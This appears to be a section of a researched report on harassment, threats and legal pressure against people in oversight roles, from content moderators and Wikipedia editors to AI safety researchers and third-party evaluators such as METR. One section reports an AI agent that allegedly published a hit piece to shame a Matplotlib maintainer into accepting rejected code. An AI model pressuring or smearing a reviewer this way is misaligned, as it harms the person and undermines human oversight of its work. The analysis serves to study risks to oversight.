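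These affidavits come from a lawsuit in which 185 moderators say that Sama dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, refused to consider them. Musambi's *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* (2024) quotes their lawyer as saying that the case can now proceed and that they want $1.6 billion in compensation. The moderators have a financial interest in showing that Sama treated them badly, so the threats need independent confirmation. But workers who believe their employer will call them liars or dismiss them have good reason not to report a threat.

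The documents don't show whether anyone left a rebel video online out of fear. Such a decision would look like an ordinary error, but Facebook could check for this by having moderators elsewhere review a sample of the same posts without knowing the original decisions. If the Nairobi team had approved far more of the rebels' posts than the second team did, but about the same share of other posts, fear would be a likely explanation.

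### Local staff and the threat of arrest

The best evidence that threatening an employee can change a company's decision comes from Russia. Before the September 2021 parliamentary election, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny offered an app that showed voters which candidate had the best chance of beating Vladimir Putin's party in their district. The government wanted Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores.

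In a passage reproduced by the blog Global Nerdy, *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown* (Miller and Menn, 2022) reports that agents then came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow. They gave the company 24 hours to remove the app, or she would go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents came to her room and told her that time was running out.

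Google removed the app on the first day of voting. A person close to the company told Fortune (2021) that it did so after officials threatened to imprison local staff. Meduza (2021) reports that Apple also removed the app, on the grounds that its content was illegal in Russia. The companies had legal and financial reasons to comply, since Russian courts had already banned the content and regulators had warned of new fines. But both had resisted that pressure until the threats of arrest, so the threats are the most likely reason for the change, at least at Google. Both companies restored the app after the election. The threat affected both the executive who faced it and Navalny's supporters, who lost the app during the vote.

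Roth describes similar pressure in India. Police went to an employee's home after the government asked Twitter to block accounts involved in protests. They also went to Twitter's offices in 2021 after the company labelled posts by a politician from the ruling party. *Indian Police Visit Twitter Offices as Modi Goes on Pandemic Offense* (Yasir and Schmall, 2021) reports that officers from an antiterrorism unit arrived with television crews to deliver a notice, although the offices were empty because of the pandemic. Roth says Twitter's executives then required top-level approval for any sensitive decision about India.

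An Indian minister later rejected Dorsey's account of this period, saying that "no one was raided or sent to jail" (quoted in DW's *India denies threat to shut down Twitter*). This denial does not contradict the reports of police visits, and Twitter complained publicly at the time about police "intimidation tactics" (The Hill's *Twitter worried about staff in India after visit by police*). The government also had sources of leverage other than fear for employees. Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes India's influence over platforms largely to the size of its market and its sweeping legal powers over them.

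The clearest example of a softened judgement in Roth's essay is Twitter's handling of a propaganda campaign run by a branch of the Indian military. Twitter found the campaign and wanted to disclose it, but its lawyers warned that staff in India could be charged with sedition, which can carry the death penalty. Twitter waited more than a year and then published its findings without naming the Indian government as the culprit. According to Roth, nobody in the government had to ask for this, because the risk to employees was enough.

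In the bribes-and-threats model, the official who receives the threat also makes the decision. Here, the threatened employees were in Moscow and India, and their colleagues at headquarters in California made the decisions. The threats worked because those colleagues did not want someone else to go to prison for their decisions. A company with 100,000 employees can therefore be as easy to coerce as the employee a government can most easily arrest, and the pressure is stronger the more its decision-makers care about its staff.

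This tactic does not work on a company with no staff in the country, but some governments require companies to employ people locally. Miller and Menn report that Russia ordered 13 of the largest technology companies to keep employees there. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, calls such rules "hostage-taking laws" in Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. Democracies can also use local staff as leverage. In 2016, Brazilian police held a Facebook vice-president for 24 hours because he refused to hand over data from WhatsApp, according to the policy institute CEPA.

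Rules about local staff can also have an honest purpose. Germany required platforms to have a representative in the country so it could enforce its hate speech law. SFLC.in's *Beyond Safe Harbor* compares a British proposal to hostage-taking because the proposal would fine senior executives up to £10,000 if their companies failed to remove specific content, such as advertisements for weapons, within two days. The comparison seems too harsh, because a court would set the fine and a senior executive can usually get an advertisement removed. An employee who faces prison over a decision she can't change is in a much worse position.

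### Volunteers

Nearly 250,000 volunteers write Wikipedia and decide what stays in it, mostly under pseudonyms. In January 2025 The Forward revealed that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, planned to "identify and target" editors it believed were abusing their position to publish antisemitic content. The foundation proposed using facial recognition and a database of hacked usernames and passwords, and setting up fake accounts to trick editors into giving away personal details or clicking tracking links. It did not explain what it would do to the people it identified, and it is unclear whether it began carrying out the plan.

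Jewish organisations had made detailed complaints about Wikipedia's coverage of Israel, and an investigation into biased editing would be legitimate. The proposed methods go far beyond that, because a critic can use an article's public editing history to show that it is biased without knowing where the editor lives. The foundation appears to have lost some influence because of the plan. Editors blacklisted its website, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025). No article is known to have changed in response to the plan, though some editors may have quietly stopped editing articles about Israel.

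In August 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025) also asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to identify editors, as part of an inquiry into foreign and academic efforts to manipulate articles. It requested names, internet addresses and activity logs for every editor disciplined since January 2023 by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that settles disputes. Organised foreign manipulation is a proper subject for Congress, but the request included any editors whose offence had nothing to do with foreign influence or Israel. According to ChinaTechNews' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026), the foundation says it responded in 2025 and has no updates, which leaves open whether it supplied any names.

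The Wikimedia Foundation leaves decisions about articles to volunteers, so pressuring the foundation is an inefficient way to change one. This gives someone who wants an article changed more reason to pursue individual editors, who have no employer to pay for a lawyer and can stop at any time without losing income. Reddit also relies on volunteer moderators, but the company can close a forum without their consent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Reddit eventually took down a large pro-Trump forum whose moderators had used it to advertise a site that hosted violent content. Someone who wants a Reddit forum to change can therefore press the company instead of tracking down the moderators. The case also shows that volunteers can misuse their power and that complaints about them are sometimes justified.

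### Changes that needed no threats to staff

Platforms can also cut back moderation because their owners want to. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. He said the old system made too many mistakes and the recent election felt like a cultural tipping point. The change also suited Meta because it wanted good relations with the new administration. These reasons can explain the decision without harassment of Meta's moderators as a cause.

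The same is true of much of what happened at Twitter. Musk used his authority as owner to restore Trump's account and lay off most of the team that reviewed abusive and inaccurate posts. Roth acknowledges that platforms were cutting costs generally when they reduced their trust and safety teams, but he thinks political pressure made the cuts deeper. Neither his account nor the committee's evidence is enough to estimate by how much.

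Governments, too, can get what they want by threatening a company's business. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, reports that India issued nearly 200,000 removal orders between March and July 2026, compared with 2,300 in the year to October 2025. Since February, platforms have had three hours to comply with each order. A platform that refuses risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Meta has reportedly connected its systems to the government's portal so that they process orders without review by an employee.

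Threats to staff matter most where a company would otherwise refuse, as Google did in Russia until the agents visited its executive. They make little difference where the owner already agrees with the critics or the law makes refusal too expensive. India's automated system removes both the employee whom the police might once have visited and anyone who might have objected to an order.

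## Threats and pressure on people who oversee AI

Opponents of AI have attacked or threatened people who build it, mainly executives and employees. People who check AI companies from outside have more often faced legal demands and attacks on their reputations. The public record up to December 2026 is thin, and much of it is criminal allegations and accounts from one side of a dispute.

### Threats from opponents of AI

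On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an internal alert warned that he wanted to hurt the company's staff, and he may have been looking for weapons. Kirchner had already disappeared, and Fortune (2026) reported that he was still missing in April 2026. It also reported that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. The alleged threat was to OpenAI's employees in general, including its safety researchers, and there is no sign that he singled the researchers out for their work.

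The most serious attack happened on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threw a firebomb at his home. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document police found on him that called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and supposed addresses.

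State prosecutors charged the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home with trying to murder both Altman and a security guard (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Barr also reports that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days after the firebombing, but the gunfire alone does not establish a motive.

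Altman runs OpenAI and does not hold an oversight role, but a threat to kill anyone in the building extends to the safety researchers who work there. The same threat today could also extend to outside assessors on the premises.

Anthropic has had a series of less violent incidents. On 15 April, a man got into its lobby with an envelope bearing a senior executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The police made no arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job under a false name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate employees' children. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report both incidents in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. They also saw records of several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. "Employees" could include safety researchers and trust and safety staff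 as well as engineers or receptionists.

Two more threats came through Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the police that the user intended to kill its employees. He told a local news site that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by 4 September (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man in South Korea who threatened the company's headquarters. Anthropic passed his messages to the FBI, and the police who visited him found nothing dangerous.

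Anthropic learned of these two threats because it monitors conversations with its product. It is also developing a system to track activists who oppose AI, according to *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). An evaluator with thirty staff has no chatbot conversations to monitor. A threat against it would be less newsworthy than one against Altman, and it might prefer not to disclose the threat. News reports are therefore a poor guide to how many threats evaluators receive. The public attacks on METR described earlier, including the Foundation for Freedom Online's article, were criticism, not threats.

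Local politicians have also become targets. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "no data centers". Gibson had supported a proposed data centre in a residential area. Councillors have an oversight role because they help decide whether a data centre may be built, but they do not oversee the AI models that will run inside it. Unlike most of the cases in other fields, this attack put pressure on an official to be stricter. A councillor who votes against a data centre because he fears for his family has lost his independence as much as an inspector who is frightened into approving one.

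The Soufan Center, which studies security threats, found some of the most threatening language in local disputes over data centres. Its *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a study by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who suggests that attackers may turn to people like Gibson as executives improve their security. The same reasoning could apply to evaluators, who are easier to reach than Altman. But people who fear AI have less reason to attack someone who looks for its dangers, unless they see the evaluator as part of the industry.

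Threats to executives can still affect oversight indirectly. Ellis and colleagues report that the threats have made executives reconsider how they talk to a wary public about their products. Some may stop making grand promises about replacing workers. If they also say less about what could go wrong, outsiders will lose one source of information about the risks.

### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

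Some people blame the attacks on warnings that AI could kill everyone. Techdirt makes this argument using the case of Kirchner, who had suggested that almost anything he did was justifiable because he believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". Someone who believes that can come to see hurting a few employees as self-defence.

The firebombing appears to fit this pattern. CP24 (2026) reports that the accused man had written about AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". According to the Soufan Center, his online activity began with an interest in AI safety, moved to a fear that AI threatened human existence, and then to an endorsement of martyrdom. A week after the attack, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who contrasted people who expect AI to bring a life of leisure with "doomers", who he said have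 a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". OpenAI benefits if the public stops listening to people who warn about its products, but that does not make Lehane's argument wrong.

Organisations that warn about AI say they reject violence. The accused man had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and posted regularly on its chat server. That group and many others distanced themselves from the attack and from violence as a form of protest. Stop AI says it removed both Kirchner and its other co-founder in 2025. Its break with Kirchner is better evidence that a group rejects violence than a statement issued after an attack, because it shows that a group can refuse to follow a member towards violence. But expelling him also left the group with less influence over what he did next.

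Anger at AI has many sources besides fear of extinction. Fortune (2026) lists AI's effects on the environment, lost jobs, its use in war, and lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths, including those of teenagers. The note at Gibson's house was about data centres. AI companies have also contributed to the anger, since their executives have spent years describing the technology as dangerous. If warnings radicalise people, the companies' own may do so too.

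Two cases are not enough to establish whether extinction warnings lead people to threaten others, particularly as the defence in one of them says the man was psychotic. A person in that state may fix on whatever frightening idea is in the news. Kirchner's case is stronger evidence because he reportedly gave the belief as his justification. Extinction warnings probably influenced a few people who went on to threaten others, but nobody can judge how dangerous the warnings are without knowing how many people believe them and harm no one.

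This dispute also affects how candid people in oversight roles are. A safety researcher may conclude that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe. If she gives a lower figure in public for fear that a stranger might react violently to the real one, people who rely on her will underestimate the danger. It is reasonable to ask her to explain how uncertain the figure is, condemn violence and avoid calling named engineers murderers, none of which requires her to change the figure.

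### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI sent legal demands to people whose work was closer to oversight. Elon Musk was suing the company to stop it from becoming a for-profit business, and OpenAI used discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of that case, to subpoena organisations that had criticised the change. At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

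One subpoena recipient was The Midas Project, which monitors the conduct of leading AI companies. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI and organised an open letter that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. He has an oversight role because he checks what companies do and reports it, although he cannot make them change anything. Another recipient was Encode, a policy group with three staff that worked on SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, is better described as a critic than an overseer because he campaigns for rules that others would enforce. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that also received a subpoena, wanted the state's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit.

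OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or the rival company Meta had funded or directed its critics. Its subpoena to Encode, whose nine requests thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, also asked for all of the group's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". The Midas Project received similar demands, except for the one about the bill.

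Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and anyone who enters a lawsuit should expect questions about their funding and involvement. He said requests for "all" documents are standard wording that lawyers later negotiate down. He also said the subpoenas were not a separate lawsuit against Encode or Calvin (The Decoder). The Midas Project had not taken part in the case, but Kwon said it had campaigned against the same restructuring that Musk opposed, which raised questions about coordination. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company mainly wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and to know whether the funders owned stakes in its competitors (The Decoder).

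It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against it. If one had, the court and the public would have had good reason to know, just as they have reason to know who pays an evaluator. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk, and that anyone could have looked up his group's public tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year.

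The search for Musk's money does not explain why OpenAI needed everything Encode had on a bill that would regulate the company. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how that search was relevant to the lawsuit at all. He thought demands on this scale could suit litigation between giant companies but were oppressive for small nonprofits, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

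Calvin believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate supporters of SB 53 while the legislature was still debating the bill. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with the subpoena at his home during dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that he had been told the server phoned Calvin to arrange a time. Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed the bill. According to Calvin, OpenAI had asked the governor to exempt any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which would have removed much of the bill's effect.

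The timing and breadth of the demands make Calvin's suspicion reasonable, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI offered to withdraw a subpoena in return for silence or support. The demands were disproportionate by the standard set out earlier for lawful pressure, but their purpose is still disputed.

#### The cost to small organisations

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of The Midas Project's income for a year. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is his own account, but it is plausible that such a dispute would deter insurers. The effect could also outlast the subpoena, since a group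 without insurance has to consider the cost of a lawsuit each time it publishes.

The demands also put confidential sources at risk. The Midas Project's report drew partly on private conversations with former OpenAI employees, and complying fully would have given the company material that could identify them. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI asked for, but a former employee who read about the subpoena might still hesitate to talk to him or another watchdog, which could keep what that person had seen from the public.

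On 29 August 2025, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling affected only some of the subjects in the subpoenas. The president of the Future of Life Institute had received a subpoena personally in August, and the organisation received its own on 2 October.

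Calvin said that Encode objected to handing over its private communications and that OpenAI never replied. But Kwon said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. By then the governor had signed SB 53.

Neither man gave up his work. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life and kept the full story to himself until the bill became law, because he did not want to distract from the bill. Johnston said the demand had failed but might have worked if he had been a little less experienced or more easily intimidated. Their persistence does little to show how people considering similar work reacted when they read about the subpoenas. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the subpoenas had also done harm by leading journalists to write about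 them instead of the restructuring.

Activists have also used subpoenas. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's defence team served one on Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. This was embarrassing, but a company of OpenAI's size can answer a subpoena without diverting anyone from its main work, whereas Johnston had no other staff.

### Employees who speak out

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Kwon said that OpenAI staff were free to express their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company. Achiam's post shows that he thought speaking honestly could end his career, but not that anyone punished him for it.

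The most prominent case of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead who remained at Anthropic, wrote that he agreed. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger has an oversight role because he studies whether models behave as people intend. After resigning, Coxon could speak more freely but could no longer see the company's work as an employee.

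Online attacks on AI safety organisations and their ideas rose sharply after Coxon resigned, as described earlier. That is not evidence that anyone threatened him or Hubinger. Much of the public response was ordinary disagreement, which both researchers had invited by making their views public. For example, Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start than alignment.

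What happened at work is less clear. Coxon, Hubinger and the two companies did not respond to Hall's requests for comment. Hubinger's willingness to contradict his employer's public image suggests that at least some senior safety researchers can speak candidly. Junior colleagues may be less willing to do so, because a company could replace them much more easily. They might also fear reprisals that no outsider would notice, such as a dull assignment.

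### An AI agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent (a program that can carry out tasks by itself) put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib. Matplotlib is a widely used code library for drawing charts, and its maintainers review changes that other people propose, then accept or reject them. This is an oversight role, although Shambaugh oversees software rather than an AI company.

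Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. In a summary quoted in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), he says the agent then "autonomously wrote and published a personalized hit piece" about him. He believes the piece was meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He calls this the first known case of its kind outside a laboratory and warns that agents now in use might carry out blackmail threats.

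He described the agent as "of unknown ownership", so his summary does not show what instructions a person had given it. Daniel Feenberg, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, objected that nobody can call the attack autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that a human is responsible in any case. Feenberg is right that nobody can tell from the published article alone whether the attack was autonomous. The owner may have ordered it, or may have told the agent to be persistent and then stopped paying attention. The difference affects how much blame the owner deserves, but Shambaugh had to deal with the same article in either case.

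The case closely resembles the bribes-and-threats model described earlier, because a reviewer refused a specific favour and then suffered for it. It also suggests how agents could make such attacks easier and less risky. A person writing a hostile profile has to spend hours on research and may put their own reputation at risk. An agent can research and write one for very little money, and an anonymous owner risks much less.

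In the earlier worked example, the cost of punishing someone (ρ) was 1, and the group needed at least 25 at stake before it was worth acting. If ρ falls to 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the best threat rises from 5 to about 9.9 and the smallest stake worth acting on falls to about 0.5, so a dispute one-fiftieth as important could provoke an attack. Few people would have spent a day writing an exposé of a volunteer over some rejected code, but an agent makes even a grievance that small easy to pursue.

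These numbers are only illustrative and assume that a cheap attack hurts as much as an expensive one. If readers learn to ignore hostile machine-written articles, attackers will need more of them to do the same harm, and the cost will rise again. A target can also reply, as Shambaugh did by publishing his own account, which drew press coverage. But a volunteer who has to spend an evening answering each article may decide to stop reviewing code.

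Accepting the code might not have helped Shambaugh either. He did not know who controlled the agent, so nobody could have promised him that the attacks would then stop.

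## How exposed each AI oversight role is

The fourth premise is that AI oversight roles share the features that made other roles vulnerable. Six features of the older jobs plausibly made harassment more likely or more harmful:

1. The public knows the overseer's name.
2. The overseer's verdicts have identifiable losers.
3. Few people are able to do the job.
4. The overseer depends on the overseen party for access or money.
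5. No employer is willing to pay for the overseer's defence.
6. The job has a place in a partisan conflict.

The groups described so far are a poor test of whether these features attract harassment, because all of them work in fields already known for it. A feature they share might be just as common in professions that face little harassment. Financial auditors, for example, publish verdicts that can ruin a company and are paid by the companies they check, but they are not known for receiving death threats. Comparisons within a field are more informative, because they show how the people who suffered most differed from their colleagues.

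### How well the older fields support each feature

Being publicly named is the risk factor for harassment with the best evidence. In public health, executives reported harassment from outside their department far more often than the workforce as a whole. Executives are more likely to be publicly named, but they also make the decisions that people resent, so some of that gap comes from their power. The Facebook bug that revealed moderators' profiles to suspected extremists is a clearer example, because it exposed the moderators' identities without changing their work. One moderator fled the country afterward.

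There is also good evidence that partisan conflict attracts hostility. Turnover among election officials rose more steeply in places that Biden won than in places of similar size that Trump won, and most of the people who attacked disinformation researchers came from one side of American politics. The evidence that partisan hostility makes people leave is weaker, because Ferrer and colleagues found similar turnover in places with more and less harassment.

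There is moderate evidence that people are more exposed to harassment when specific people or groups lose out from their decisions. Italian mayors suffered more attacks when they seemed to be doing fewer favours for criminal firms, and Russian officials threatened a Google executive over an app that could have made Putin's party lose seats. But a lot of abuse comes from strangers who haven't lost anything.

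An employer's refusal to pay for a defence probably affects how much damage harassment does more than it affects the chance of being targeted. Stanford ended its rapid election research while the University of Washington continued its own, and some security researchers withdrew findings because their employers would not defend them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two universities differed in other ways and the rest comes from a survey of volunteers.

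The scarcity of qualified people also matters mainly because it affects how much damage harassment does. Most departing election officials had successors with relevant experience, whereas several states responded to vacancies among health officers by putting one person in charge of multiple counties. None of these fields is as small as AI testing, so the case for considering scarcity rests largely on the fact that each departure removes a larger share of a smaller field.

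The older fields offer the least evidence about how overseers depend on the party they oversee. An election clerk, for example, does not need a candidate's permission to count votes. Disinformation researchers come closest to this kind of dependence, because some relied on federal grants while studying matters in which the federal government had an interest, and the government then cancelled those grants. The best evidence comes from AI evaluators' own accounts of their work.

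### What evaluators depend on companies for

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the compromises behind its assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could not block the report. However, each company could redact its own information, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved that information's release.

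METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But nobody had threatened METR, so anyone looking for judgements softened by harassment would first have to allow for the effect of these relationships.

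METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had tighter terms. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report that Anthropic gave them. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions. In response to its comments, the reviewers made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of their methodology, but did not change any conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's veto power therefore did not prevent named reviewers from publishing serious criticism. It could still have affected what they chose to write, and the public might never learn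 of a review that a company had vetoed.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by 春夏冬, the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members use company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

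A company that lets an outside evaluator publish its conclusions can still withhold the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred. But readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which makes it harder for METR to defend a finding against a hostile critic.

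METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

When a company grants an evaluator access voluntarily, opponents can also remove the evaluator by pressuring the company until it ends the arrangement, much as critics of the Stanford Internet Observatory pressured its university. There is no sign that this has happened to METR. Sacks and the Foundation for Freedom Online attacked the plan for embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic went ahead with it the following month. But Anthropic had already committed publicly, and a less enthusiastic company might have used the controversy as a reason to delay. Gyges's objection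 that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority also applies when outsiders pressure it to do so.

METR does not depend on AI companies for money. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, so it would probably survive if one frightened donor withdrew. A smaller evaluator with a single funder might not survive that loss.

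If a company stopped supplying free computing, METR could pay for some of it itself, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

Apollo Research's six-person team at OpenAI and the British and American government institutes also rely on companies for access, although a government can threaten to legislate if a company refuses.

### What losing two people can do

Suppose five people can run a key evaluation, and losing two of them within a year halts it. If each has a 15 percent chance of leaving that year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's, the chance that all five stay is 0.85⁵, or 44.4 percent. The chance that exactly one leaves is 5 × 0.15 × 0.85⁴, or 39.2 percent. That leaves about a 16 percent chance that two or more leave and the evaluation stops. If harassment doubled each person's chance of leaving to 30 percent, the chance of a halt would rise to about 47 percent,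 nearly three times as high.

Even a small effect would matter. If harassment raised each person's annual chance of leaving from 15 to 20 percent, the team would lose an average of one more person every four years, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. But the chance of a halt in any given year would rise from 16 to 26 percent.

Resignations threaten elections much less than AI testing, because thousands of jurisdictions run their own elections. High turnover can make many election offices somewhat worse, but a few resignations cannot halt the count nationwide. If the only team able to run a particular AI test loses two people, that test stops for every company.

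The calculation assumes that people leave independently, but a campaign against a whole team puts every member under pressure at once. Departures can also encourage further departures, as when the entire staff of one election office resigned in August 2022. Suppose a campaign comes in one year out of ten, and each member then has a 60 percent chance of leaving, compared with 10 percent in other years. The average chance of leaving is still 15 percent, and the chance of a halt in a random year is still about 16 percent, but in a campaign year the chance of a halt is 91 percent. The long-run chance of losing at least four of the five within a year also rises, from about 0.2 to 3.4 percent. Recovery is harder after four departures than after two, because there may be nobody left who knows how to train replacements.

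Five is a realistic size for such a team. Three people wrote METR's October review. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Two departures might not halt the work, because METR lists 25 technical staff on its website and could move someone across from another project. Confidentiality would slow this down. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model. A replacement would have to start without that knowledge and, where a company approves each assessor individually, as OpenAI does for Transluce, would also have to wait for approval. The resulting delay might be a few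 weeks, which may be enough to miss a model's release.

### Ratings by role

The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has measured how often people in these roles are targeted. A high rating means someone in the role is about as likely to be targeted as the chief election official of a large, politically contested county, and a low rating means they are no more likely to be targeted than people in most professional jobs.

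| Role | Chance of targeting | Damage to oversight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety researchers | Low to medium | Medium | Many sign their work and share a building with executives who receive threats. Their employers can pay for lawyers and guards, but also control their careers and decide what happens to their findings. |
| Third-party evaluators | Medium | High | Teams are small, companies control access, and critics have already drawn some evaluators into partisan conflict. Few of their findings have forced a company to do anything. |
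| Government institute staff | Low to medium | High | The state can defend them, and an institute can publish under its own name. Skilled staff are hard to replace, and a new government can narrow or end the work. |
| Independent red-teamers | Medium, mainly legal threats | Medium | Many have no employer to defend them, and a company can close their accounts. They can use pseudonyms, and someone else may find the same flaw. |
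| Content moderators | High for well-known managers and for workers whom armed groups can identify; otherwise low | Medium | Their decisions have immediate losers. Companies can replace most workers, but a decision made out of fear looks like an ordinary mistake. |
| Former employees who speak out | Medium to high | Medium | They are named, accuse powerful companies and have no employer behind them. Their warning is already public, but attacks on them may silence colleagues who still have access. |

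The roles most likely to be targeted differ from those where targeting would do the most damage. A former employee such as Jacob Coxon is a more obvious target than a tester at AISI, but the tester could take months to replace. Third-party evaluators are the greatest concern because they are moderately likely to be targeted and the potential damage is high. They have most of the six features to some extent, although a well-funded organisation such as METR can afford to defend its staff.

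Company safety researchers can be publicly linked to their employer's risk judgements. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put their names to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which gives the company's judgement that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. The report also names two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Naming these people lets readers see who is responsible, but it also makes them easier for an angry reader to blame if the judgement proves wrong.

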